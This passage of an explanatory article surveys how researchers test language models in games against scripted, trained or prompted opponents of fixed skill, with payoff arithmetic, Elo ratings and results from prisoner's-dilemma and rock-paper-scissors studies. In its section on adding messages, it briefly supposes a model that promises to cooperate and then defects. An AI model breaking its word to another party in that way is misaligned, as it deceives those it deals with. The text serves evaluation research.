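# Fixed-skill opponents in the evaluation of language models' social behaviour

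## Why the opponent is held fixed

Language models now act as assistants and agents that bargain, share out work and talk with people or other programs over many turns, so researchers test how hard they bargain, whether they cooperate and when they deceive. A common test is a game with at least one other player. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) divides these games into those based on choices, with little or no talk (the prisoner's dilemma, poker, auctions), and those played mainly through talk (negotiation, the hidden-role game Werewolf).

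The opponent varies considerably from test to test. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 social games, lists earlier benchmarks that used hand-written bots, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as opponents. Some evaluators choose a fixed-skill opponent, whose policy does not change during or between evaluations. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a player has seen to what it does next.

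### What a rising score can mean

In a simple example, a seller will accept any price from 60 upwards and a buyer will pay at most 100. A deal creates gains of 40, which the price divides between them. At 78 the seller gets 18 of the 40, or 45%, and at 82 the seller gets 22, or 55%. A language model (the tested model) plays the seller in thirty dialogues with the same buyer and can read the transcripts of earlier dialogues. It averages 45% of the gains in its first ten dialogues and 55% in its last ten.

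If the seller gets a higher price in later dialogues, either player may have changed. The evaluator is looking for adaptation, a change in the tested model's behaviour caused by what it has observed of this opponent. For example, the tested seller may have noticed that the buyer raises its bid after every refusal. But if the buyer is a language model that also keeps its old transcripts, it may have concluded that this seller never yields and started to bid high at once. If the buyer runs on a company's servers, the company may have replaced it between the fifteenth and sixteenth dialogues. The table lists the main possible explanations.

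| Possible cause of the rise | With a fixed opponent |
|---|---|
| The tested model adapted to this buyer | Remains: this is the effect under study |
| The buyer learned from earlier dialogues | Gone |
| The provider updated the buyer | Gone, if the evaluator controls the version |
| The buyer happened to play softly in the last ten | Gone only if its policy has no random element |
| The tested model happened to play well in the last ten | Remains |
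| The later tasks were easier | Remains |
| The tested model came to understand the rules better | Remains |

Chance alone can produce a large gap between two blocks of dialogues. If the seller's share in a single dialogue has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the dialogues are independent, the difference between two averages of ten dialogues has a standard error of 15 × √(2/10), or about 6.7 points. A gap of ten points or more in either direction would then occur by chance roughly one time in seven. With forty dialogues in each block, it would occur about three times in a thousand.

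The evaluator can easily control for task order by shuffling the tasks or reversing their order in half the runs. Familiarity with the rules is harder to separate from adaptation, because both grow with experience. A seller that has only learned that it may refuse an offer will do better against any buyer, so the evaluator can test the model against a held-out opponent, one that played no part in the earlier dialogues, and measure how much of the gain carries over. A control run in which the model keeps no memory of earlier rounds also helps. None of these checks works if the provider replaces the tested model partway through, so the evaluator has to fix that model's version as well as the opponent's.

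An opponent that learns can also hide adaptation. If seller and buyer improve at the same pace, the split doesn't change, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that neither learned anything.

### Scripted, trained and prompted opponents

A scripted opponent follows explicit, handwritten rules. For example, the buyer could open at 62 and raise its bid by 2 after each refusal until it reaches 90. Anyone can work out the best response from this rule, meaning the policy that earns the most against that opponent. If the dialogue can run long enough, the seller should refuse fourteen times and sell at 90, which gives it 30 of the 40, or 75%. The evaluator can then see that the rise from 45% to 55% still left the seller 20 points below the maximum. The weakness of this buyer is that it reacts only to refusals, so pleading or lying gets the seller the same bid as saying no.

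A trained opponent learns its policy by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes rewarded actions more likely. Its developers then freeze it, meaning they stop updating its parameters. Training can produce strong play in games too complicated for a hand-written rule, but the resulting policy is a large set of numbers that is hard to interpret. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the best response to it, for instance by training a second policy against the first.

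A prompted opponent is a language model instructed to play a given strategy, and it can hold a real conversation. It is fixed only if its weights (the learned parameters), prompt and sampling settings are all fixed. The prompt includes any record of earlier dialogues the model receives, so a buyer that can still read its old transcripts may learn from them even if its weights don't change. Even a fully fixed prompted opponent usually picks its words partly at random, so the same offer can draw a different reply on a second run. Instructions also don't guarantee that the model will play the intended strategy. Feng and colleagues describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024 in which play was highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and one in which detailed personas failed to produce the matching behaviour.

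### Policy, behaviour and skill

An opponent with a fixed policy can still behave differently depending on what the other player does. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. Over a hundred rounds, it cooperates every time with a partner who always cooperates, but only once with a partner who never does. Judged by their moves alone, these would look like two different players. Similarly, the buyer above may concede more in the last ten dialogues than in the first ten because the seller now refuses more often, which is part of the effect the evaluator is trying to measure. The evaluator therefore has to check that an opponent is fixed by inspecting its rule, or by giving it the same history more than once and comparing the replies (or, if it randomises, the spread of replies).

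Skill is how well a policy does at a given task against a given set of players. He et al. had ten language models play one another. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in three games: Sheriff of Nottingham, which is about bluffing past an inspector; the word game Insider; and the Minority Game, in which players try to pick the less popular option. Its weights were the same throughout, but no single level of skill describes its results. The term "fixed-skill opponent" is therefore safe to use only if the writer also states the task and the other players.

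The usual way to put a number on skill is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_model)/400))

A model rated 1100 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, against an opponent rated 1000. At equal ratings, the expected score is 0.50.

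The formula uses only the difference between the two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to both changes nothing. Suppose the seller's figures were expected scores in a game with winners and losers, not shares of a price. A move from 0.45 to 0.55 would then correspond to a swing of about 70 points in the gap between the two players. The evaluator can credit all 70 to the tested model if the opponent is fixed. Otherwise, the model may have gained 70 points, the opponent may have lost 70, or the swing may be a mixture of both. For the same reason, a rating scale needs an anchor, which is an opponent or level that stays constant while evaluators estimate the other ratings from match results. He and colleagues set the average of their ten models at 1000, so adding a stronger eleventh model would lower the others' ratings even if they played the same way.

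### Programmed partners in psychology

Psychologists used this design on people long before language models existed. In the 1960s and 1970s, they paired volunteers with preprogrammed strategies in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. By 1971 there was enough of this work to fill a 35-page review in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, *Effects of programmed strategies on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oskamp, 1971).

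A later experiment shows the advantage of a programmed partner particularly well. In Pool and Grofman's *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, an undated paper that cites work from 1977, 41 young people in West Germany played three games of 100 rounds against a computer. There was no talk; the players typed 1 or 2 at a terminal. Mutual cooperation paid the player 5 pfennigs a round and mutual defection paid nothing. A player who defected on a cooperating computer won 8, and one who cooperated with a defecting computer lost 3. The computer copied the player's previous move with probability p, which was 5/8 in some games and 7/8 in others, and otherwise did the opposite.

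Because the opponent's rule is known, the best reply can be calculated. A player who always cooperates meets cooperation with probability p and earns on average 5p − 3(1 − p), or 8p − 3. A player who always defects earns on average 8(1 − p). Constant defection is therefore the best reply when p is below 11/16, and constant cooperation is best when p is above it. The experimenters had picked one opponent strategy on each side of this threshold. At p = 5/8, defection earns 3 pfennigs and cooperation earns 2. At p = 7/8, cooperation earns 4 and defection earns 1. Pool and Grofman note that a calculus of rationality could be used only because the opponent was programmed.

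Leaving out the first and last rounds, people cooperated 30% of the time against the 5/8 strategy and 49% against the 7/8 strategy. That difference is in the direction the arithmetic favours, but it is much smaller than for a perfect calculator, who would never cooperate against the first and always cooperate against the second. About half the players met the 5/8 strategy first, and their cooperation rose from 32% to 48% in the second game. The rest met the strategies in the opposite order, and their cooperation fell from 42% to 26%. Averaged over all players, cooperation was 37% in both the first game and the second, so practice alone hardly changed the average, which a design with only one order could not have shown.

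Some players received a hint that the computer kept to one strategy throughout the game, and that this strategy might depend on their own moves. The hint was meant to help, but it raised cooperation against both strategies, including the one that rewards defection. Against that strategy, cooperation rose from 25% to 37%, which cost the players money. Knowing that an opponent is fixed therefore changes how people play, sometimes for the worse, which bears on how much an evaluator should tell a tested model.

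Pool and Grofman expected their results to carry over to games between two people, provided that players can credibly commit to a strategy. That is a big condition, because a human partner, unlike a programmed one, can give up on a strategy, take offence or try something new.

### How much the partner changes the result

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent figures for language models in full conversation, though the study was designed to measure something else. The researchers trained four small language models to pursue a private goal in dialogue without spoiling the relationship, then tested them with several partners that were also language models. One set of tests used SOTOPIA-π, a collection of invented everyday scenes for two characters, and another language model judged whether the tested side had reached its goal. The table gives the percentage of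 goals reached by three of the tested models, averaged over repeated runs. The number before B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Tested model | Partner: Qwen2.5-7B | Partner: Qwen3-8B | Partner: Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 33.5 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 43.3 | 45.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 64.9 | 75.3 |

GPT-5.5 scored 78.9% with a copy of itself as partner, nearly 22 points more than with the smallest partner. The choice of partner affected Qwen2.5-7B's score about as much as training did. An evaluator who tested it with Qwen3.5-35B before training and with Qwen2.5-7B afterwards would have seen its score fall from 44.6% to 43.3% and concluded that the training had failed. When the partner stayed the same, training raised the score by between 7 and 12 points, whichever partner was used.

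Scores in these scenes rose with larger partners, whereas in the price negotiation a more capable buyer should leave the seller with less. The two characters' goals in these scenes often need not conflict, and a more capable partner may be easier to reach an agreement with. The judge may also give higher scores to dialogues that read well. Wang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ratings on 100 dialogues and found a correlation of 0.93 for goal achievement, so the judge is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern, though the comparison could have missed a small bias. The effect was smaller on AgentSense, a set of multi-character scenes from film and television scripts, where GPT-5.5 scored between 88% and 94% whichever partner it had, probably because its scores had little room to rise.

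Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, found partner effects in a simulated social network. Agents running on five different language models wrote posts and commented on one another's, and the study measured how many comments each post drew. In networks with two models, the model behind an agent accounted for 10.2% of the variation in comments per post. The figure rose to 27.8% when the analysis also included which other model was present. Adding terms raises such a figure slightly in any case, but is unlikely to raise it this much. The effect also varied by pairing: agents running on gpt-oss-20b commented on posts by Magistral-Small agents 34% less often than random mixing would predict, while Gemma agents did so only 12% less often. Because receiving comments on a network is very different from winning a negotiation, the study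 supports the general point about partners but provides little evidence of the effect's size in two-player dialogue.

He and colleagues cite that study as evidence that a model's score depends on whom it plays, but they respond with a round robin rather than a fixed opponent. Every player meets every other, so each model faces a balanced mix of opponents. This is a sensible way to rank ten models against each other. It is less suited to telling whether one model has changed over thirty dialogues, or whether next year's model bargains better than this year's, because the ratings depend on that particular group of players. He and colleagues acknowledge that Elo ratings are relative. They include a player that moves at random as a fixed point of comparison, but even its results depend on the other players, and they leave comparisons with stronger rule-based strategies to later work.

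## Repeated dilemmas against hand-written strategies

Each player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, so an evaluator can write the opponent's whole policy in a sentence. The points below come from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). The tested model's points come first in each cell.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
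|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Model defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Defecting earns more in any single round, but over ten rounds two players who always cooperate earn 80 each, and two who always defect earn 50.

The always-cooperate and always-defect scripts make the same move in every round, while tit-for-tat copies the model's previous move. A fourth script, defect-once, defects in the first round and cooperates in every later round, even if the model retaliates.

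A model that cooperates in the first round against defect-once earns nothing in that round. If it never cooperates again, it earns 10 points in each of the other nine rounds and finishes with 90, while the script finishes with 10. If it retaliates once and then goes back to cooperating, both finish with 74. This pairing therefore shows whether a model retaliates and whether it forgives. Always-cooperate tests whether a model exploits a cooperative opponent. If the model defects throughout, it earns 100 points and the script earns none. If it cooperates throughout, both earn 80.

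The next table gives the model's ten-round total for four ways of playing. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

| Model's policy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against defect-once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 80 | 0 | 80 | 72 |
| Always defects | 100 | 50 | 55 | 95 |
| Tit-for-tat | 80 | 45 | 80 | 74 |
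| Grim trigger | 80 | 45 | 80 | 90 |

Of the four scripts, only defect-once gives four different totals. An evaluator who used only the other three could not tell a forgiving model from one that keeps defecting for the rest of the game after its opponent defects once.

### GPT-4 and the opponent that defects once

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The preprint dates from May 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The models first played 1,224 games against one another, covering six families of games in which two players each choose between two moves. The researchers then studied two games closely, adding scripted partners. Every game lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. The prompt listed the rules and past results and labelled the moves with neutral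 letters such as J and F. Players could not send messages.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the scripts were always-cooperate, always-defect and defect-once. GPT-4 cooperated with defect-once in the first round and defected in the other nine. It cooperated with always-cooperate in all ten rounds and defected against always-defect in nine. All three results match grim trigger exactly. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round even against always-defect, and so earned nothing against it. Claude 2 defected nine times in ten against always-cooperate and earned 98 of the 100 available points.

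Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish". Selfishness is hard to reconcile with its play against always-cooperate, where it scored only 80 points and didn't defect even in the tenth round, when the script could no longer have retaliated.

The evidence that GPT-4 was unforgiving is also ambiguous, because defect-once keeps cooperating after its one defection whatever the model does, so continued defection is the best response. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how this partner would play, it defected in all ten rounds. A better test would use an opponent against which forgiving earns more, such as suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the model's previous move. Grim trigger would earn 50 against it, while a model that cooperated throughout would earn 72. If a model still refused to cooperate, an evaluator could rule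 out sound calculation as the reason.

When another variation of the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again after the defection. The payoffs had not changed, so its earlier refusal to cooperate depended at least partly on how the prompt described the other player.

### Failing to take turns

The second game was Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Both earn nothing if they choose differently. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it earns 10 and the other earns 7. People often solve this by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote a script that alternates between the two options, starting with the one the model prefers.

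GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round, so it matched the script in half of them and earned 50 points. Alternating would have earned 85. This is stronger evidence of a weakness than the result on forgiveness, because GPT-4 lost points by repeating its choice.

A failure of this kind could mean that the model didn't detect the pattern, or that it did but didn't act on it. Akata and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could predict the other player's moves. It coordinated better when they asked it to state a prediction before choosing, and the same prompting led to more coordination and joint cooperation with human players. A score against a script therefore depends on how evaluators elicit the model's moves as well as on its ability, so they need to keep the elicitation procedure fixed too.

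Some later models have not had this problem. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that in repeated games of Battle of the Sexes, Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated to the end, GPT-4o reached moderate coordination, and Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination. But both players in each game were language models, so these results don't show which of them adapted.

### Ten scripts in a changing population

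Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered small commercial models in tournaments with ten scripts. The scripts included tit-for-tat, suspicious tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a player that moves at random, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. A player scored 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. After each round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. The models saw the history of moves and wrote a short rationale before each choice, but again the players exchanged no messages.

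Varying the ending probability is a useful test of whether a model adjusts to incentives, because it changes the best response. If p is the chance of ending after each round, an average match lasts 1/p rounds (ignoring the cap). Against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout earns 3/p on average, and defecting throughout earns 5 + (1 − p)/p. Cooperating therefore earns more when p is 10% (30 versus 14), but defecting earns more when p is 75% (about 5.3 versus 4).

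Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves at 10%, 77% at 25% and 2% at 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 88% at 10%, 87% at 25% and 96% at 75%. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini is strategic and ruthless, and that the OpenAI model is trusting to a fault.

The experiment gives only moderate support for such general descriptions. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, and after each of five phases they gave successful players more copies and removed unsuccessful ones. The mix of opponents therefore changed even though the scripts' rules were constant. By the fourth phase of the 75% tournament, 17 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini and the other seven played suspicious tit-for-tat. The OpenAI model had already died out, although its average score per move over the tournament was 2.17 against Gemini's 2.21. The rule for updating the population squared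 each player's relative score, so modest differences in score can lead to extinction.

Random match lengths also add noise. The older Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged more points per match against grim trigger than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, despite cooperating slightly less. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this to chance differences in match length. An evaluator can remove much of this noise by drawing one set of match lengths in advance and using it for every model.

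### Asking for the whole strategy

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible results of a previous round, repeating each question 50 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The basic prompt called the moves L and R and did not name the game. From the answers, the researchers inferred each model's policy, which anyone can use to calculate how that policy would fare against any hand-written strategy.

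GPT-4o's answers amounted to grim trigger, as GPT-4's had. Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a round in which the other player had exploited it, but cooperated after every other result, including mutual defection. Against always-defect, this policy would alternate between cooperating and defecting. With Payne and Alloui-Cros's payoffs, which Pal and colleagues also used here, it would earn 5 points over ten rounds and always-defect would earn 30. A player who cooperated with this policy throughout would also earn 30, so constant defection has no advantage over cooperation. If each round has even a small chance of being the last, constant defection earns slightly more, because each 5-point round comes before a 1-point round.

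These calculations assume that a model's next move depends only on the previous round. In a real match against always-defect, the model would see a growing list of defections and might well stop offering to cooperate. Pal and colleagues found some sign of longer memory when they described two previous rounds. Claude now defected even after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. The method is therefore very good at describing a model's initial policy, but only playing full matches can show how the model adapts.

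The researchers ran ten-round games between the five models. When the prompt gave the exact number of rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, and the other four models never defected. Defecting in a known last round is the best reply to any opponent, so the other four gave up easy points, as GPT-4 had done against always-cooperate.

### From moves to disposition

Pal and colleagues provide the best reason to be cautious about calling a model forgiving, ruthless or trusting on the basis of moves like these. They changed the models' apparent character by adding one sentence to the prompt. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models defected almost constantly. Four of the five cooperated unconditionally when told to "Be a saint". These results are unsurprising because the models were following instructions, but the much more ordinary request to maximise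 their own points also pushed Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini to almost constant defection, while GPT-5 and Llama remained conditional cooperators. Payne and Alloui-Cros's prompt included a similar goal and the basic prompt of Pal and colleagues did not, so differences between the two studies may come from the instructions as much as from the models.

The overall cooperation rate is a poor measure of disposition because it depends on the partners. In a tournament with three language models, one type of script and a random player, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 92.5% of its moves, compared with 85% when it played among the ten scripts. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that it recognised more sophisticated opponents. A simpler explanation is that it met fewer defections and so had less to retaliate against. How often a model cooperates after a particular result is more informative. In the move after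 being exploited, Gemini cooperated 9% of the time in that tournament and 3% among the scripts. Its policy therefore probably shifted a little, though far less than the word "recognised" implies, and these figures still combine results against different opponents.

Conclusions from a scripted game are easiest to defend when they are limited to the conditions tested, such as "with this prompt and these payoffs, the model stops cooperating after one defection". It is reasonable to call the pattern a disposition if it persists when the wording changes and when the model plays against scripts that reward different behaviour.

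### Recognising a strategy or working it out

The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat appear in many textbooks. Feng and colleagues warn that classic games may be in the models' training data, in which case good results could overstate the models' strategic reasoning. A model might play a famous strategy whatever its opponent does, which involves no adaptation. It might use the opponent's moves to identify a familiar strategy and recall the right reply. This is adaptation, but it may be of little use against an opponent outside the textbooks. Or the model might work out a rule it has never encountered.

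One of Payne and Alloui-Cros's own scripts, the "Bayesian" player, considers only four possible opponents: tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always-cooperate and always-defect. After each move it updates the probability of each and plays the best response to the most likely one. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, it grew from two copies to seven, more than any other player. A player can therefore succeed against well-known scripts by recognising them, without being able to understand an unfamiliar one.

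Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that uncertain match lengths, random players and other language models made memorised answers much less useful. Gemini's cooperation collapsed when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, which rules out a single memorised strategy that ignores the prompt. But Gemini could have learned from textbooks that cooperation breaks down when the future is short, and could have recognised the game from its standard payoffs and moves labelled C and D. Two other language models coded a sample of the rationales and agreed that about three quarters considered the opponent's behaviour, but one counted only explicit guesses about the opponent's type, while the other accepted any reference to its past moves.

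Changing the labels is the easiest control. Akata and colleagues tried three pairs of letters and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. GPT-4 still refused to forgive in nearly all the combinations. Joint cooperation was 10% or less in all but two, both of which used coins. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was reacting to the words "cooperate" and "defect", though a model can still recognise the game from its payoff structure.

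Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs by raising the cost of cooperation in steps from 0 to 10, while mutual cooperation continued to pay 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as the cost rose and almost always defected when it reached 10. Claude gave the same pattern of answers at every cost below 10. Its answers also did not change with the stated chance that the game would end, even when this was 50%. These results are consistent with a stock strategy, but also with a strong preference for restoring cooperation.

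Unfamiliar scripts are the most direct test. For example, an opponent might cooperate only if the model's last two moves were different. With the standard payoffs, a model that alternates between cooperating and defecting will soon earn an average of 4 points a round, which is the maximum. Constant cooperation eventually earns 0 and constant defection 1, so a model relying on textbook habits would do badly. Payne and Alloui-Cros's study can't provide this test because all ten of its scripts are established strategies.

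Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used a much larger set of 240 strategies and also replaced one script with another partway through a match. The switch is a good idea because it tests whether a model that has identified its opponent notices when the opponent's strategy changes. If the evaluator sets the timing in advance, the two scripts and the switch still form a single fixed policy. The results are too unreliable to support a conclusion. The paper's table shows language models recovering after 3.7 rounds and people after 5.4, but its introduction says that the models adapt worse than people. The study had only ten human participants, and the main text doesn't name the models.

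### Adding messages

None of the experiments so far let players send each other messages. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares play without messages to play in which participants can write freely in each round. The researchers gave the benchmark, which has 24 games including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to 11 language models and 50 people. Tit-for-tat, always-defect and a random player serve as rule-based baselines. Each tested model plays 50 episodes in each communication setting against every type of opponent in the evaluation pool, which probably includes these scripts.

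Moves, stated reasoning and messages receive separate scores, and language models judge the last two. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 pro scored 94 for its moves, 96 for its reasoning and 79 for its communication, while people scored 86, 82 and 89. A game without messages would not have revealed the gap in communication. However, the headline scores combine all opponents, so they don't show how a model treated tit-for-tat compared with always-defect, even though such comparisons are the main use of scripted opponents.

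Letting players send messages changes what a game measures. In Battle of the Sexes, the alternating partner could propose taking turns, and the model would no longer have to discover the pattern from the moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate doesn't alter the payoffs, but the evaluator can compare it with the model's next move. A model that promises to cooperate and then defects has broken its word, and may have planned to do so when it made the promise.

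The script also has to include the opponent's messages. Defect-once could apologise after the first round and call its defection a mistake. Akata and colleagues put similar information in the instructions, where GPT-4 had little reason to doubt it, but the model would have to decide whether to believe it from an opponent. A written rule can send such an apology at a set point, but it can't answer a follow-up question that its author didn't anticipate.

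## Rock-paper-scissors bots and the measurement of learning

In rock-paper-scissors, players can't cooperate and no move counts as kind or selfish, so the game measures little apart from how well a player reads its opponent. Both players choose at the same time. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who picks each move with equal probability will average zero against any opponent, because whatever the opponent plays, one move wins, one draws and one loses. If a model stays above zero for long, its moves must fit its opponent's in some way, usually because it has found a pattern. None of the games in this section includes conversation.

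A random opponent can serve as a control. No player can beat one in the long run, so a rising score against it suggests luck or a fault in the test. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022) tested human players against exploitable and unexploitable computer opponents. The players came close to random play against the unexploitable opponents and learned to beat the exploitable ones.

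### From the first observation to the best response

Suppose a scripted bot opens at random and then always copies the model's previous move. The model isn't given this rule and compares three candidates: the bot copies the model's last move, the bot plays the move that the bot's own last move would have beaten, or the bot plays rock in every round after the first.

| Round | Model | Bot | Model's score | Rules that still fit |
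|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | −1 | All three |
| 2 | Rock | Rock | 0 | All three |
| 3 | Paper | Rock | +1 | Copying; always rock |
| 4 | Paper | Paper | 0 | Copying |
| 5 | Scissors | Paper | +1 | Copying |
| 6 | Rock | Scissors | +1 | Copying |

By the end of round 4, copying is the only remaining explanation for the bot's moves. The bot will next play the model's last move, so the model's best response is whatever beats that move. The model does this from round 5 and can keep winning by cycling through scissors, rock and paper.

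What the model can learn depends on what it plays. If it had played rock throughout, the copying bot would have been indistinguishable from one that always plays rock. Learning is also slower if the bot sometimes breaks its rule, because one mismatch no longer rules a candidate out. With a bot that copies 90% of the time, each match multiplies the odds that it is copying rather than playing at random by 2.7 (0.9 divided by 1/3), so three matches in a row multiply them by about 20.

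### Five measures of adaptation

An evaluator can describe the model's progress in several ways, and some of them require knowing the best response.

| Metric | Calculation | Needs the best response? |
|---|---|---|
| Change across games | Average score in the last games minus average score in the first | No |
| Rounds until the best response | Rounds played before the model starts to play the best response and keeps to it | Yes |
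| Shortfall from the best response | Expected score of the best response minus the model's score | Yes |
| Recovery after a switch | Rounds or games the model needs to regain its earlier level after the opponent changes strategy | No |
| Transfer to held-out opponents | Gain against held-out opponents divided by gain against familiar ones | No |

The six rounds above make up one game, in which the model scored 2. Suppose the model remembers what it learned and plays a second game. It loses the first round, playing scissors against the bot's rock, then plays the best response in the other five and wins them all. It scores 4, so the change across games is +2.

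The best response earns an average of 5 points a game, with 0 from the opening round, when the bot plays at random, and 1 from each later round. The model's shortfall is therefore 3 points in the first game and 1 in the second. The shortfall in the second game comes from the opening round, which the model lost through bad luck. If the evaluator counts only rounds 2 to 6, the shortfall is 2 points in the first game and 0 in the second. The change in score shows that the model improved, and the shortfall of 0 shows that by the second game it had nothing left to learn about this bot.

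The number of rounds a model takes to find the best response can be hard to determine. In round 3 the model played paper, which was the best response, but it didn't play it again in round 4. A model that plays at random will choose the best response a third of the time, so the evaluator should require several in a row. Random play would produce five in a row from a given round about once in 243 attempts.

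### Brockbank and Vul's bots

In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), the psychologists Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul used scripted bots to find out which patterns people can detect. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study in Brockbank's doctoral dissertation, *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (2023).

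In the first experiment, 217 students each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots. Each bot followed its rule 90% of the time and played each of the other two moves 5% of the time, so a player who knew the rule could win 90% of rounds. Players earned 3 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss, so random play averaged two thirds of a point per round. Win rates are therefore easier to interpret than points, since random play wins one third of rounds.

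The rules differed in how much history they used. Four bots, including the copying bot, based their next move on a single previous move, either their own or the player's. Two others also used the last result, for example by repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss or a draw. The most complex bot used both the last result and its own previous change of move.

People won between 59% and 67% of rounds against the four simplest bots, about 40% against the two that reacted to results, and 34%, no better than chance, against the most complex. Against the two that reacted to results, people rose above chance only in the last hundred rounds. Even then, they won reliably only after a draw, so they had learned just one part of the rule.

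The average win rate against the simple bots was about 60%, but the standard errors imply that individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Chance alone would produce less than 3 over 300 rounds. Some people probably found the rule early and others late or never, so the average doesn't mean that the typical player half understood it. Evaluators of language models can run into the same problem when they average over repeated runs, and should look at the spread as well as the mean.

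Brockbank left out one obvious rule, under which the bot plays the move that would lose to the player's last move. Anyone who keeps repeating the same move beats this bot without noticing the pattern. A gain is evidence of adaptation only if a simple habit couldn't have produced it.

The second experiment used eight adaptive bots, which looked for patterns in the player's moves. The simplest counted how often the player repeated a move, switched to the move that beats it, or to the one it beats. It predicted that the player would do the most common of these again, and played the winning reply. People beat three of the eight bots and broke even with two, but lost to the three that kept the most detailed counts.

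Although these bots learn about the player, they are fixed-skill opponents because their counting rules never change. In principle, a player who kept the same counts could win almost every round by predicting the bot's moves, except when counts are tied and the bot chooses at random. But a change in score over the rounds is hard to interpret, because the bot's predictions may improve as it collects data.

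### People and models against the same bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B against all fifteen bots. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each bot, with the same payoffs as in the human experiments and a prompt based on the participants' instructions. Before each move, the model received the rules and a complete record of the game so far.

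The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people overall, largely because they approached their best win rate sooner. People eventually reached a similar level. The three models also did better than people against the two bots that reacted to results. Neither people nor models could exploit the most complex of the non-adaptive bots. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people fell below the chance level and the three models stayed only slightly above it, so the models avoided being exploited but remained far from the best response.

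GPT OSS 120B played worse as games went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make use of a long record. A single average over 300 rounds would have hidden this decline, which is a good reason to report scores over time.

The comparison between models and people is uneven, even though both played the same bots. The models could reread every earlier round, while people saw only the latest result and a running score and had to remember the rest. The students in Brockbank's first experiment also took an average of 691 seconds for 300 rounds, or 2.3 seconds a round, whereas the models used their default amount of reasoning before each move. The study shows that these models, with a written record, found simple patterns faster than students playing quickly from memory, but not whether the models would still be faster if people had the same record and more time.

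To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score. The programs had to predict each player's next move while remaining simple. The program for human players tracked only how often the opponent had played each move, which takes three numbers. The programs for the Gemini models tracked how often each move followed each other move (nine numbers), and the one for GPT 5.1 looked one round further back (27 numbers). Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win more because they model the opponent in more detail.

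This is plausible, and the programs are presented only as hypotheses about how the players choose. But the program for people also keeps a table of how well each move has done after every combination of the two players' previous moves. A player could beat the four simplest bots with such a table, without predicting the opponent. The program also uses one set of parameters for all the participants, so it may not fit either those who found the rule or those who didn't.

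### Finding a pattern and using it

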